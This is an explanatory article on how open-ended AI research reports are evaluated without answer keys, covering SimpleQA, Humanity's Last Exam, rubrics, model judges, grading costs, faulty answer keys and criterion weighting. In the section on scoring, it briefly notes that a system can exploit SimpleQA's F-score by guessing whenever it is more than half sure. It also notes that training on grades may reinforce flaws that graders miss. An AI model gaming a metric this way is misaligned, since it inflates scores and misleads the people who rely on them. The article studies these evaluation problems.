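# Evaluating Open-Ended AI Reports When There Is No Answer Key

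## What is an open-ended synthesis task, and what does an answer key do?

An open-ended synthesis task is a request to combine many sources into a report, a review or a recommendation, with many acceptable results. Analysts, civil servants and research assistants do this work, and people now also give it to AI systems that run on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An AI agent that searches, reads sources and writes a long cited report is called a deep research system. According to *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), such a system splits a complicated question into smaller ones, looks for evidence on each, keeps a running record of its findings and writes up the result with sources attached. The survey lists market analyses and policy briefs among the common uses.

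Researchers mostly use benchmarks to measure how good an AI system is. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can test a new system and compare the result with older ones. Scoring usually needs an answer key, a stored correct answer that a grader uses to mark each response right or wrong. With a good key, a grader needs little knowledge of the subject, two graders will nearly always give the same mark, and a computer can do the marking. A report usually has no such answer to store. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks written by specialists, call it "almost impossible" to establish a standard answer to a complex research query.

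### Two requests about Japan

"What share of Japan's population was 65 or over in 2020?" is a question, while "Assess Japan's elderly consumer market from 2020 to 2050" is a commission on the same subject.

The population question has an official answer. The Statistics Bureau of Japan's *Population and Households of Japan 2020* (2024) reports that 36.0 million of the country's 126.1 million people, or 28.6%, were aged 65 or over on 1 October 2020. With that figure as the key, a grader only has to compare each answer with it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), sets out marking rules for SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Under those rules, "28.6%" is correct, and so is a paragraph on ageing in Japan that contains the figure and nothing that contradicts it. "23%" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is marked as not attempted.

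Somebody still had to choose which figure to use as the key. FRED, an economic database from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, carries a World Bank series, *Population ages 65 and above for Japan* (2025), that gives 28.9% for the same year. Neither figure is a mistake. The World Bank series uses United Nations population estimates, while the Statistics Bureau used its own census and imputed missing information. But SimpleQA's rules require a number to match the key to its last significant figure, so a system that answered 28.9% would be marked wrong. The question writer can fix this by adding "according to the 2020 census" to the question or by putting a range in the key. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a corrected edition of the benchmark, uses a range for the longitude of Lilongwe, accepting anything between 33.7586 and 33.8022.

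The market report has no single figure that an answer key could store. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), a paper on deep research for businesses, describes the commission in more detail. The client wants to know how many elderly people there will be, what they might spend on clothing, food, housing and transport, and how their habits and willingness to spend may change. The population question is only one of 49 sub-questions in the outline, and it concerns the elderly percentage of the population in each decade. The paper's conditions for finishing that sub-question include giving figures from three official bodies and noting any discrepancy between them. A disagreement between sources is a defect that a question writer should remove from a short-answer test, but a reader of the market report would want to know about it.

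Most of the other sub-questions have no official answer. For example, any estimate of what people over 85 will spend on transport in 2040 depends on assumptions about pensions, prices and health, which two competent analysts could set differently. They could also disagree about what the report should focus on. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing such reports, illustrates this with two responses to the same request. One builds three demand scenarios and finds that total demand in 2050 could stay stable if higher spending per person offsets a smaller elderly population, but warns that this depends heavily on the income assumptions. The other focuses less on the total and divides customers into groups, such as older adults who live alone and may need home care and deliveries, or active retirees who may spend on travel. Both may meet the request, but if either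 were the answer key, the other would fail.

So the grader of a market report has to make several judgments. Wu and colleagues sort theirs under five headings:

- responsiveness, or whether the report covers what the client requested and keeps within the limits set;
- evidence, meaning the quality of the sources and how well they support the claims;
- reasoning, which takes in the depth of the analysis, the stated assumptions and the validity of the inferences;
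- synthesis, or how well the findings come together into something of use for the task;
- readability.

A grader can settle some of this by reading one report alone, such as whether the spending estimate states which population it covers and what it assumes. Other points require comparing two reports, such as whether the scenario model is worth more to this client than the breakdown by customer group. In the total score, responsiveness and evidence count for 30% each, reasoning and synthesis together for 20%, and readability for 20%. A reader who wants the forecast and doesn't mind clumsy prose would choose different weights.

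### Verifiers, rubrics and model judges

A verifier is any procedure, program or model that decides whether an answer, claim or criterion holds. A few lines of code that search for "28.6" would almost be enough for the population question. The market report needs a more elaborate check, commonly one based on a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one task. The verifier decides whether the report meets, partly meets or fails each criterion. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people wrote between 20 and 43 criteria for each of 101 requests, with weights from −5 to 5. Negative weights penalize faults such as false statements and digressions. A rubric for the market report might award five points for including a population projection for each decade and two for treating people in their late sixties separately from people over 85, and subtract four for a spending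 total with no source.

A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, often applies the rubric. Language models also grade short-answer tests, but that is a much smaller job. SimpleQA's grader, a version of ChatGPT, compares each response with the stored answer to check whether they agree. When Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses themselves, they disagreed with the grader on two. Without an answer key, the same kind of model has to judge whether a forecast is sound with no stored answer for comparison.

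Du and colleagues give their judge a reference report, an existing report to compare the new one against. The judge scores both reports on the same criteria, and the final mark is the new report's score divided by the sum of the two scores. A report as good as the reference therefore gets 0.5, and a better one gets more, whereas no response can beat an answer key. The reference reports came from another AI system, Google's Gemini, so they are only a known point of comparison.

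Keys also matter for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. The reward is checkable when a verifier can compute it with a definite test, such as whether the answer matches a key. Shi and colleagues describe a method called Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, which trains a model to write search queries and rewards it only when the documents it finds enable a language model to give the correct final answer. A developer could train a model this way on thousands of questions like the one about Japan's population. The market report has no checkable reward, so a developer who wants to train on that task has to use a rubric or a model judge instead of a key.

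### What the short-answer benchmarks contain

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have only one correct answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" wasn't allowed, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both true, so the writer had to ask for a city or a company. Two people answered each question independently, and it stayed in the dataset only if their answers agreed. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000, from which Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are still flawed. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the naval reserve.

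Humanity's Last Exam also has short answers, but its questions come from experts in advanced academic fields. GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, and BrowseComp put more weight on finding information. A system may need several rounds of searching and some reasoning to reach the short answer. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) places these tests in a sequence: developers of deep research systems began with hard reasoning questions, then added questions that require web search, and only later started to grade whole reports.

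AI systems now score much higher on Humanity's Last Exam than they did when it was released. The best score on the full set was 8% when Phan and colleagues published the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Later that year, Sharma and colleagues cited 26.6% for deep research. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. The test's makers have also issued a refined version of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, according to Artificial Analysis in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026).

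Scores on SimpleQA are older, so they are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The best model in the original paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. On the corrected edition, Haas and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro led with a score of 55.6. Both figures measure recall alone, so they aren't comparable with scores from systems that use a search engine.

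Even with an answer key, the test maker has to decide how to score the answers. The 55.6 is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of all questions a system gets right and the share it gets right among those it attempts. Wei and colleagues point out that a system can exploit this measure by guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure. They suggest an alternative that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank, and subtracts points for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a system has to be right on more than nine in ten of its attempts to finish above zero. How much worse a wrong answer is than a blank depends on what the user needs the answer for.

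Changing the answer key can also change the score. When Haas and colleagues replaced exact numerical keys with ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. They then dropped questions that every leading model in their comparison got right, to leave room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6.

### What a score measures

Construct validity is whether a score measures what people say it measures. SimpleQA is supposed to measure factuality, but 119 of its original questions ask when Colombian municipalities were founded. A model with a gap in Colombian local history could lose almost three percentage points, even though few users would notice the gap. Haas and colleagues fixed this fault by reducing the number of those questions.

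A harder question is whether systems that are better at short factual answers are also better at writing long, fact-filled responses. Wei and colleagues say this "remains an open research question", and acknowledge that they set aside the open-endedness of language models to make factuality measurable. A system could give the elderly share of Japan's population as 28.6% every time and still build a poor forecast on it.

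ChatGPT Deep Research, running GPT-6, came first of nine systems on CompareDR with a total of 83.08. That total is higher than the 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, but this doesn't show that reports are easier, because the two scores measure different things. The 74.2% is the share of questions on which the model's answer matched the key. The 83.08 combines ratings against criteria with estimates of how each report would compare with the other systems' reports, so it depends partly on which other systems were included.

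### Hard to do, hard to check, hard to agree on

People often call a task "hard" without saying whether it is hard to do or hard to check. A question from Humanity's Last Exam may take years of study to answer, but a clerk with the answer key can mark it in seconds.

An answer can be hard to check even when everyone agrees on what would settle it. In tests by Du and colleagues, reports from Gemini's deep research system contained an average of 111 citations that supported the statements attached to them. Checking them all takes a lot of reading, though two careful readers would probably find much the same errors. Similarly, a forecast of how many people over 65 Japan will have in 2050 can't be checked yet, but there will eventually be a clear answer.

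Disagreement about what is good may remain even after more checking. A retailer deciding what to stock might prefer the report on customer groups, and a finance ministry the one with the demand scenarios, even if both accept every fact in the two reports. When Du and colleagues had specialists score reports, the specialists agreed on which of two was better in 68% of cases. Some of the disagreement in the other 32% will come from haste or gaps in knowledge and some from real differences in what people value, but we can't tell from the figure how much comes from each.

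Requests can leave more or less room for such differences. Sharma and colleagues rate each of their requests separately on how many subjects it spans, how many dependent steps of reasoning it takes, and how much it leaves unspecified. In one of their examples, a person who wants to move into a growing line of work asks what to consider. This leaves a lot unspecified, but a careers adviser could answer it sensibly in five minutes. By contrast, a problem that takes a long chain of calculations can be fully specified and have a single number as its answer.

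Han and colleagues turned 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam into open-ended tasks. Specialists rewrote each question as a request for a report and removed anything that gave away the conclusion. The subjects were as advanced as before, but the team could no longer grade the results by matching them to the old answer key. Instead, it needed 101 rubric items and, for every task, a specialist's notes on what an adequate report should contain.

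## Why is a short answer cheap to check and a report costly?

Jason Wei, first author of the SimpleQA paper, points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that checking a solution can take far less work than finding one, about as much, or far more. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. Wei also gives the example of a diet. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether that does people any good.

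In the report on Japan's elderly consumers, the statements about the present are like those in the essay, and the forecasts are like the diet. Whether checking the report takes longer than writing it also depends on who writes it. An analyst might spend three weeks writing it and a reviewer two days checking it. If a deep research system writes it in twenty minutes, the reviewer still needs two days.

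### Five properties of an easily checked task

Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to verify. The population question has four of them, while the market report has none fully and only some partially.

| Property | Share of Japan's population aged 65 or over in 2020 | Assessment of Japan's elderly consumer market, 2020 to 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, once the question names the census | On the population figures, yes; on what to focus on, no |
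| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Yes | No |
| Scalable to verify: many solutions at once | Yes, with a few lines of code | Only with a model judge or a large staff |
| Low noise: the check follows quality closely | Yes, for the figure itself | Weakly |
| Continuous reward: easy to rank many solutions | No, an answer is right or wrong | Reports differ by degrees, but readers rank them differently |

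A report takes too long to read to be checked in seconds. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, reports from Gemini's deep research system averaged about 7,500 words. At 250 words a minute, reading one takes half an hour, not counting time spent checking its sources. A model judge can read a thousand reports at once, so a client who trusts its grades can evaluate reports at scale. Noise in the grades is harder to remove, because even specialists often disagree about which of two reports is better.

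The last property is less common. Under SimpleQA's rules, 28.5% and 12% are equally wrong, and all correct answers tie. Wei points out that most benchmarks are like this, but that averaging over many questions still gives a score that can rise in small steps. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, has all five properties. A computer can test whether they fit, and a smaller outer hexagon is always better. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes and tests solutions, works on problems of this sort. Market reports also vary in quality, but there is no measurement like the hexagon's width to rank them by.

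Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law. It is a rule of thumb, since he gives no unit for measuring either kind of ease. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the popular benchmarks can't show how AI does on tasks that are hard to verify.

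Quick checking may not be enough for training either. Anyone can check a proposed prime factorization by multiplying the factors, but a wrong guess at the factors of a large number gives almost no hint of how to make a better one. A learner needs some sign of progress, which is roughly what the fifth property provides.

### Paying for the check in advance

With an answer key, the work of checking is done in advance. Once somebody has solved a competition maths problem and recorded the answer, anyone can check a final answer immediately. A good set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise. Preparation doesn't always help this much. Wei's example is the request "Name a Dutch soccer player". A list of famous players would let a grader check many answers quickly, but the grader would still have to look up a player from a small club. A rubric for the market report is more like that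 list than an answer key, because it covers what its writers expected, and a good report may contain something they didn't think of.

Grading has three costs. Somebody has to build the standard (B), apply it to each output (A), and check that the grader applies it properly (C). If the same standard serves for n outputs, the average cost of grading one is

(B + C) / n + A.

Suppose it takes half an hour to write the population question, find the census figure and confirm it, and five seconds to compare an answer with the key. Checking the grader takes almost no time here. If only one system answers the question, grading its answer takes just over half an hour, including the preparation. If a thousand answers come in, the preparation adds 1.8 seconds to each, for an average of about seven seconds.

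A deployment task, which a real user sets because they need the result, usually comes up only once. A retailer needs one assessment of the Japanese market, so all the effort of setting a standard goes into evaluating a single report. The request also comes without an answer key, and to write one, the retailer would have to do much of the research they hoped to delegate.

### What a standard costs

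Sharma and colleagues used more than 2,800 hours of human labour to produce 101 requests and 2,593 rubric criteria. That is about 28 hours per request, or 65 minutes per criterion, including the time spent on the requests themselves. Three people worked on each request and its rubric. One drafted both, another sent back comments until satisfied, and a third made the final adjustments.

A person who spent five seconds on each answer could mark a system's responses to all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in six hours, about a fifth of the labour behind one of the 101 requests. This comparison favours SimpleQA because it leaves out the work of writing and checking its questions. A fairer measure is the building work per graded report. Sharma and colleagues graded three systems, so that figure was about nine hours. If other developers used the benchmark until a thousand reports had been graded per request,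 it would fall to 100 seconds.

Other teams have built criteria much faster. DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 criteria, which needed more than 400 hours of expert review according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), or about two and a half minutes each. Its makers extracted the criteria automatically from investigative articles that experts had already written, so the 400 hours don't include the research behind those articles, which probably took the most work.

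Medical notes take less work to evaluate than market reports. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how 20 clinicians wrote rubrics for notes produced by an AI system from Canvas Medical, which funded the work. A rubric was accepted only if it consistently scored the clinician's favourite note above their least favourite, and just over half passed. The clinicians spent 919 hours in total, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric, which comes to $29.50 at $100 an hour. A typical rubric had five criteria and covered part of one consultation. The clinician already had the transcript and the patient's records, so they didn't have to research the facts.

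Reusing rubrics in that project spread their cost over many notes. The team ran seven versions of the system and generated ten notes per case with each, so they graded 70 notes with every rubric they used. At $29.50 for a clinician's rubric, that comes to 42 cents a note. A language model also wrote rubrics for the same cases at two cents each, but Shah and colleagues didn't put those through the test that the clinicians' rubrics had to pass.

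Applying a rubric is cheap if a model does it. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 44,102 criteria for 144 requests, about 306 per request, from material in Wikipedia. A model judge then graded 2,304 reports for $629, or 27 cents a report. At $100 an hour, 27 cents buys about ten seconds of an expert's time. The judge's task was narrow, however. For a history of dungeon-exploring video games, for example, one criterion is that the report mentions that characters in the game *Rogue* die permanently. The judge only has to find that statement, not decide whether it belongs in the report.

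People still have to check the judge. Huang and colleagues had ten annotators with PhD-level training make 3,695 judgments to cover 12 reports. Sharma and colleagues had nine experts grade all 303 reports in their study. Based on the average lengths they give, those reports contained about 1.6 million words, which would take one person more than 100 hours to read once. A benchmark can spread this work too, but a team that switches to a different judge or a different kind of report can't assume that the old check still applies.

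A rubric for the retailer's single report that took 28 hours to build would cost about $2,800 at the clinicians' rate, and a model could then apply it for about 27 cents. Few clients would pay $2,800 to check one report. They are more likely to read it themselves and look up the few figures their decision depends on.

### Standards go out of date

A standard can also stop being correct. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took five older benchmarks of factual knowledge, picked out the questions whose answers change over time, and searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, the stored answer was out of date for between 24% and 64% of these questions, depending on the benchmark. One key still gave China as the world's most populous country, though India has overtaken it. The percentages are approximate, because human reviewers accepted only about 90% of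 the answers in a sample of the searches. GPT-4o-mini would have been marked wrong for giving the current answer to between 17% and 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the benchmark.

A question writer can often prevent this by naming a date. The answer to "What share of Japan's population was 65 or over in 2020?" will stay the same unless the census is revised, whereas "What share is 65 or over?" needs a new key every year. Naming a date helps less with the market report, because the client wants to know how things stand now. If a rubric asks for the latest population projections or the current pension rules, somebody has to follow the subject and update the rubric. In the formula, each revision adds to B, and n stays small because each version is soon out of date.

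### Is checking easier than producing in general?

People who hope to delegate work to AI systems often assume that checking the work will be easier than doing it. AI safety researchers disagree about how far this is true. The usual argument for it comes from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems can't be solved quickly. Critics reply that NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the argument doesn't show that checking is easier than solving for other problems.

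Checking an answer can be harder than producing one. It's easy to write a program that eventually stops running, such as one that prints a word and ends. But no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

Defenders answer that a customer can turn down any program that doesn't obviously stop, and can ask for a simpler one or for a proof. Similarly, someone who needs a shelf that can hold 50 kilos can order one rated for 100 instead of testing a doubtful one to its limit.

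How hard an answer is to check also depends on what the producer supplies with it. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is hard for anyone who sees only the product to establish that it has exactly two prime factors. Checking becomes easy if the producer also supplies the primes. Citations and calculations can make a report easier to check in the same way. If the report on Japan only states that people over 85 will spend less on transport, the grader has to search for evidence, whereas a source, a page number and a calculation would show the grader where to look. A client can therefore make checking easier by insisting on these and sending back any report without them. Even then, nobody can yet confirm the forecast for 2040.

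The critics' argument is strongest when someone has to confirm that something is absent. A competent programmer can usually confirm a security hole that someone else points out, but to establish that a program has no holes, the programmer has to consider everything an attacker might try. A layperson can see whether a website's pages load but not whether the site leaks passwords, so Wei is only partly right that any layperson can quickly verify whether a site like Instagram works. Defenders propose using other AI systems to look for flaws, since people can then check each reported flaw. Critics respond that fixing flaws one at a time never shows that none are left. They add that the shortage of known examples of uncheckable flaws is weak evidence that they are rare, because people wouldn't notice such flaws even if they were common.

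For reports, this objection matters more than the example of the stopping program. If a critic tells the retailer that the report overlooked a planned change to Japanese pensions, the retailer can confirm it in minutes. But to know that the report overlooked nothing important, the retailer would need to know the field. Checking a report takes a lot of work because a client who wants to act on it needs some assurance that nothing important is missing. The problem gets worse if a developer trains the system on grades, since training may then reinforce flaws that graders miss.

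### Wrong keys and lucky answers

The comparison so far has assumed that answer keys are correct, but many aren't. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't resolve the other 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation that comes with the answer, so not all 1,143 keys were wrong.

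The effect on scores gives a better idea of the damage. On questions without images, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 33.4% to 43.3% after the revision. On the subset where the team had changed the question or the key, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. A 38-point gain on the changed questions and a 10-point gain overall imply that about 26% of the questions were changed. The results for the other models imply between 24% and 29%. The revisions may lean towards answers that models tend to give, because Zhai and colleagues used disagreements between leading models and the key to help find errors, although experts made the final decisions.

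Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem on a smaller scale in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. They reviewed 99 physics questions from the same exam and judged 16 of the stored answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They also dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One of these, on metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is just as standard.

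Easier tests have errors in their answer keys too. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), an auditor, apparently a language model, disputed the keys of 93 of 827 questions (11%) from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. A disputed key isn't necessarily wrong, so this is only a rough indication of the error rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, did confirm the errors it found. It rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong keys among the 25 in a high-school exam and none among the 48 in two other exams.

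Errors in answer keys matter more as systems improve. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and a system answers 95% of the questions correctly. It will be marked wrong on nearly all of the questions with faulty keys, and on about another 4.5% because of its own mistakes, so faulty keys account for more than two thirds of its apparent errors. But a faulty key is easier to correct than a faulty judgment of a report. Anyone can challenge a published key, and one correction lets graders re-mark every stored answer. If an expert misjudges the retailer's report, probably nobody else will grade it.

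A wrong key can also mislead a grader who is checking the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven language models solutions that ended in a wrong answer and asked them to look for errors. When the prompt presented that wrong answer as the known correct one, the share of solutions in which the models flagged errors was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer.

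A correct answer can also rest on bad reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions from three leading models, of which 154 reached the right answer. Of these, 24 contained a false step, but the argument for the answer failed in only two. In one of the two, the problem was whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model's answer, "down," was correct, but its explanation was that the vibration gets weaker, which is a change in amplitude. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

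With only two failures in 154, a right answer seems to have been good evidence of an adequate argument on these questions. The other 22 errors didn't affect the answer: eight were either repaired or made while exploring an approach, seven were numerical slips, and seven were false side remarks. A short-answer test can ignore a false side remark, but in the market report it would be a false statement about Japan that the retailer might act on.

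## What makes a report good, and why is there no single correct one?

People who evaluate reports look at much the same things but group and name them differently. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracted the criteria of existing deep research benchmarks from their code and documentation and clustered them by meaning into four groups. Presentation quality is how clearly the report communicates, whatever the merits of its content. Task compliance is whether the report does what the client asked for, including what the client expected but didn't spell out. Analytical depth covers reasoning, explanations and the evaluation of evidence. Source quality is how reliable that evidence is.

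Source quality consists of citation faithfulness (whether the cited source contains what the report attributes to it) and factual correctness (whether the claim is true). If a market report gives Japan's elderly share of the population in 2020 as 23%, a figure copied from an outdated page, the citation is faithful but the claim is false.

| Ben Avraham and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
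|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation quality | Presentation quality | Communication quality | Structural coherence; format and style |
| Task compliance | Instruction following; comprehensiveness | Explicit and implicit requirements; instruction following | Request fulfilment |
| Analytical depth | Insight | Synthesis of information | Analytical soundness |
| Source quality | A separate check of citations | Use of references | Information integrity; information sufficiency |
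| No matching group | | | Ethics and compliance |

The match in the last column is only approximate, because Han and colleagues built their list differently. They began with 80 published standards from 20 fields, including research reporting guidelines and academic publishing norms, and a panel of experts condensed these into seven dimensions and 25 subdimensions. Their ethics dimension covers safety, how a report handles sensitive topics, and whether it balances perspectives. They also check whether a report states what it leaves out and what it assumes, which they place under request fulfilment.

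Criteria in the same row can favor different reports. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) defines insight as the depth, originality, logic and value of the analysis. For analytical soundness, Han and colleagues check whether the calculations are correct and reproducible by another person, and whether the argument makes any leaps. A careful but unoriginal forecast of Japanese spending could score well on soundness and badly on insight.

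How a list divides quality also affects the total score. Han and colleagues use seven dimensions, split into 25 subdimensions. Structure and format together have eight subdimensions, while request fulfilment and analytical soundness together have five. Because they average the seven dimensions, each pair counts for two sevenths of the total, or 29%. If they averaged the subdimensions instead, structure and format would count for 32%, and fulfilment and soundness for 20%.

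### Choosing the weights

Suppose a grader gives report A 90 for coverage and 60 for evidence, and gives report B 65 and 80. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 72.5. If coverage counts for 30% and evidence for 70%, B wins by 75.5 to 69. With a weight of w on coverage, the totals are

A = 90w + 60(1 − w) = 60 + 30w

B = 65w + 80(1 − w) = 80 − 15w

and they are equal when w is 4/9. So A comes first if coverage counts for more than about 44%, and B if it counts for less.

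A retailer who knows little about Japan might set the weight above that point, and one about to sign a lease might set it below. Two reports rank the same way under any weights only when one is better on both counts. For example, a report with 60 for coverage and 55 for evidence would always lose to both A and B.

The same thing happens with real systems. Han and colleagues scored 16 of them. On the five dimensions that don't concern outside information, GPT-5.2 without web search has the highest average, 6.99 out of 10, and OpenAI's deep research system is eighth. When the two information dimensions are included, OpenAI's system rises to second and GPT-5.2 without search drops to eighth, because it scored only 2.11 for information integrity.

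Weighting criteria equally is still a choice, and it can favor the worse response. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one response correctly names Paris as the capital of France, while another gets the capital wrong but scores higher because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Overlapping criteria cause a similar problem. In another example, a response that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer opening hours loses to a less informative one whose recommendation earns credit under three largely redundant criteria.

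Unequal weights don't always have the effect their author intended. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a criterion's effect on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the difference in scores. Suppose coverage counts for 70% and every report scores between 78 and 82 on it, while evidence counts for 30% and scores range from 40 to 90. Coverage can then change the total by at most 2.8 points and evidence by up to 15, so evidence mostly decides the order. In the paper's comparison, a benchmark's official weights did worse than equal weights in four of ten settings and no better in another two.

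However, rankings of AI systems often change little when the weights change. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment banking tasks, tripling the weight of one category of criteria at a time at most swapped the third- and fourth-place models, which had scored 53.6% and 53.2%. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), which tests research with images as well as text, switching to equal weights swapped only the top two systems, which were 1.18 points apart.

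One likely reason is that a report with one strength tends to have others. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) had former consultants grade 210 reports on five criteria. The correlation between pairs of criteria averaged about 0.60, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Averaging over dozens of tasks also evens out the peculiarities of single reports, but a client choosing between A and B has no such average to rely on.

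### Faults that an average can hide

A weighted average lets a strength in one area offset a fault in another. One task set by Asthana and colleagues concerns a packaging firm's freight costs. If the report miscalculates a single revenue figure for the fifth year, the firm could commit about €4.5 billion of capital spending based on that error. Good coverage and clear prose wouldn't make up for it.

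Asthana and colleagues therefore combine averaging with a veto. Half of a report's score comes from about 15 pass-or-fail checks per task, and half comes from the five criteria, each of which an expert scores from 0 to 3. But a zero on any criterion reduces the whole score to zero. A report that passes 90% of the checks and gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0 from the expert therefore scores zero, although averaging alone would give it 85 out of 100.

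The veto hardly affected OpenAI's o3-deep-research, whose mean score was 61.5 without it and 61.4 with it. Only seven of its 70 reports had a zero, and those seven had zeros on every criterion, so they would have scored very little anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 had 29 reports with at least one zero, and the veto lowered its mean from 50.2 to 38.5, which doubled the gap between the two systems from 11 points to 23. Yet the two had similar shares of acceptable reports, 15.7% for o3 and 12.9% for Claude. A report was acceptable if it had no zeros, averaged at least 2.5 from the expert and passed at least 80% of the checks.

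Medical researchers have similar rules for systematic reviews of health treatments in *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017), a checklist of 16 items. People often added up the items of the previous version, but *AMSTAR 2* advises against this because "an overall score may disguise critical weaknesses". It suggests treating seven items as critical, including the adequacy of the literature search. One flaw in a critical item lowers confidence in the review to "low", however good the rest is, and a second lowers it to "critically low".

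Somebody still has to decide which faults are critical. Shea and colleagues let users change the list to suit the review, since a thorough search matters less when a review only summarizes a known set of trials. In a market report, whether a fault is critical also depends on how the argument uses the faulty claim. A wrong population figure might do no harm in a background paragraph, but it could reverse the recommendation if the spending forecast is based on it. A veto also makes the grader's own mistakes more serious, because one undeserved zero reduces the whole score to zero.

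Multiplying scores is a less abrupt alternative. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026) calculate a report's reward by multiplying its validity by one plus the weighted total of its scores on other dimensions. If validity and the weighted total both run from 0 to 1, an impressive report with a total of 0.8 but a validity of 0.5 gets 0.9, while a plainer report with a total of 0.2 and full validity gets 1.2.

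### One expert report as the standard

Instead of listing requirements, an evaluator could use whatever a good expert report covers as the standard. In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated how much the choice of report matters. They gathered 3,079 Chinese financial research reports that 64 institutions issued between January and September 2026, and sorted them into 99 research types. Each type is one kind of analysis within one industry, such as the operations and value of oil and gas producers. Half of the types had at least 30 reports.

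Wang and colleagues then used language models to find 921 questions that recur across reports of the same type. For example, 14 of 21 reports on oil and gas producers discuss what advantage the firm has over comparable firms and whether that advantage can last. They divided this question into three required results and nine yes-or-no checkpoints, such as whether the report names the comparable firms. A report that compares the firm only with the industry average gets no credit for the comparison. The score measures how much of the required analysis is present, not whether the analysis is right.

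A typical expert report covered about half of the questions for its type. The median across types was 54%, and the averages for individual types ranged from 14% to 83%. When Wang and colleagues removed each report's own contribution to the list of questions, the median was still 53%. Some of the gap reflects differences in purpose, since reports on individual companies typically covered 73% of their questions and retrospective reviews covered 33%. Length also explains some of it, but even the longest third of reports covered only 63%.

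Wang and colleagues next had ten AI systems write reports on 98 tasks, each with a topic from one of the expert reports. They graded the results against the full standard, then against only the questions that the source report had addressed. Scores averaged 10.5 points higher with the source report's questions alone. Part of the increase arose because single reports contain more of the common questions, which the systems handle better. But random sets of questions with the same mix raised scores by only 5.6 points, and none of 200 such sets raised them by more than 8.6. Perhaps a task based on a report also tends to elicit what that report emphasizes. Copying is an unlikely cause, because the systems came across the source report's title in only 53 of 980 runs, and those runs scored no higher.

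The ranking of the ten systems changed as well. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every possible pair:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if as many pairs disagree as agree, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Between the ranking from the source reports and the one from the full standard, tau was 0.60. Ten systems make 45 pairs, so 36 pairs kept their order and nine changed it, since (36 − 9) / 45 = 0.60.

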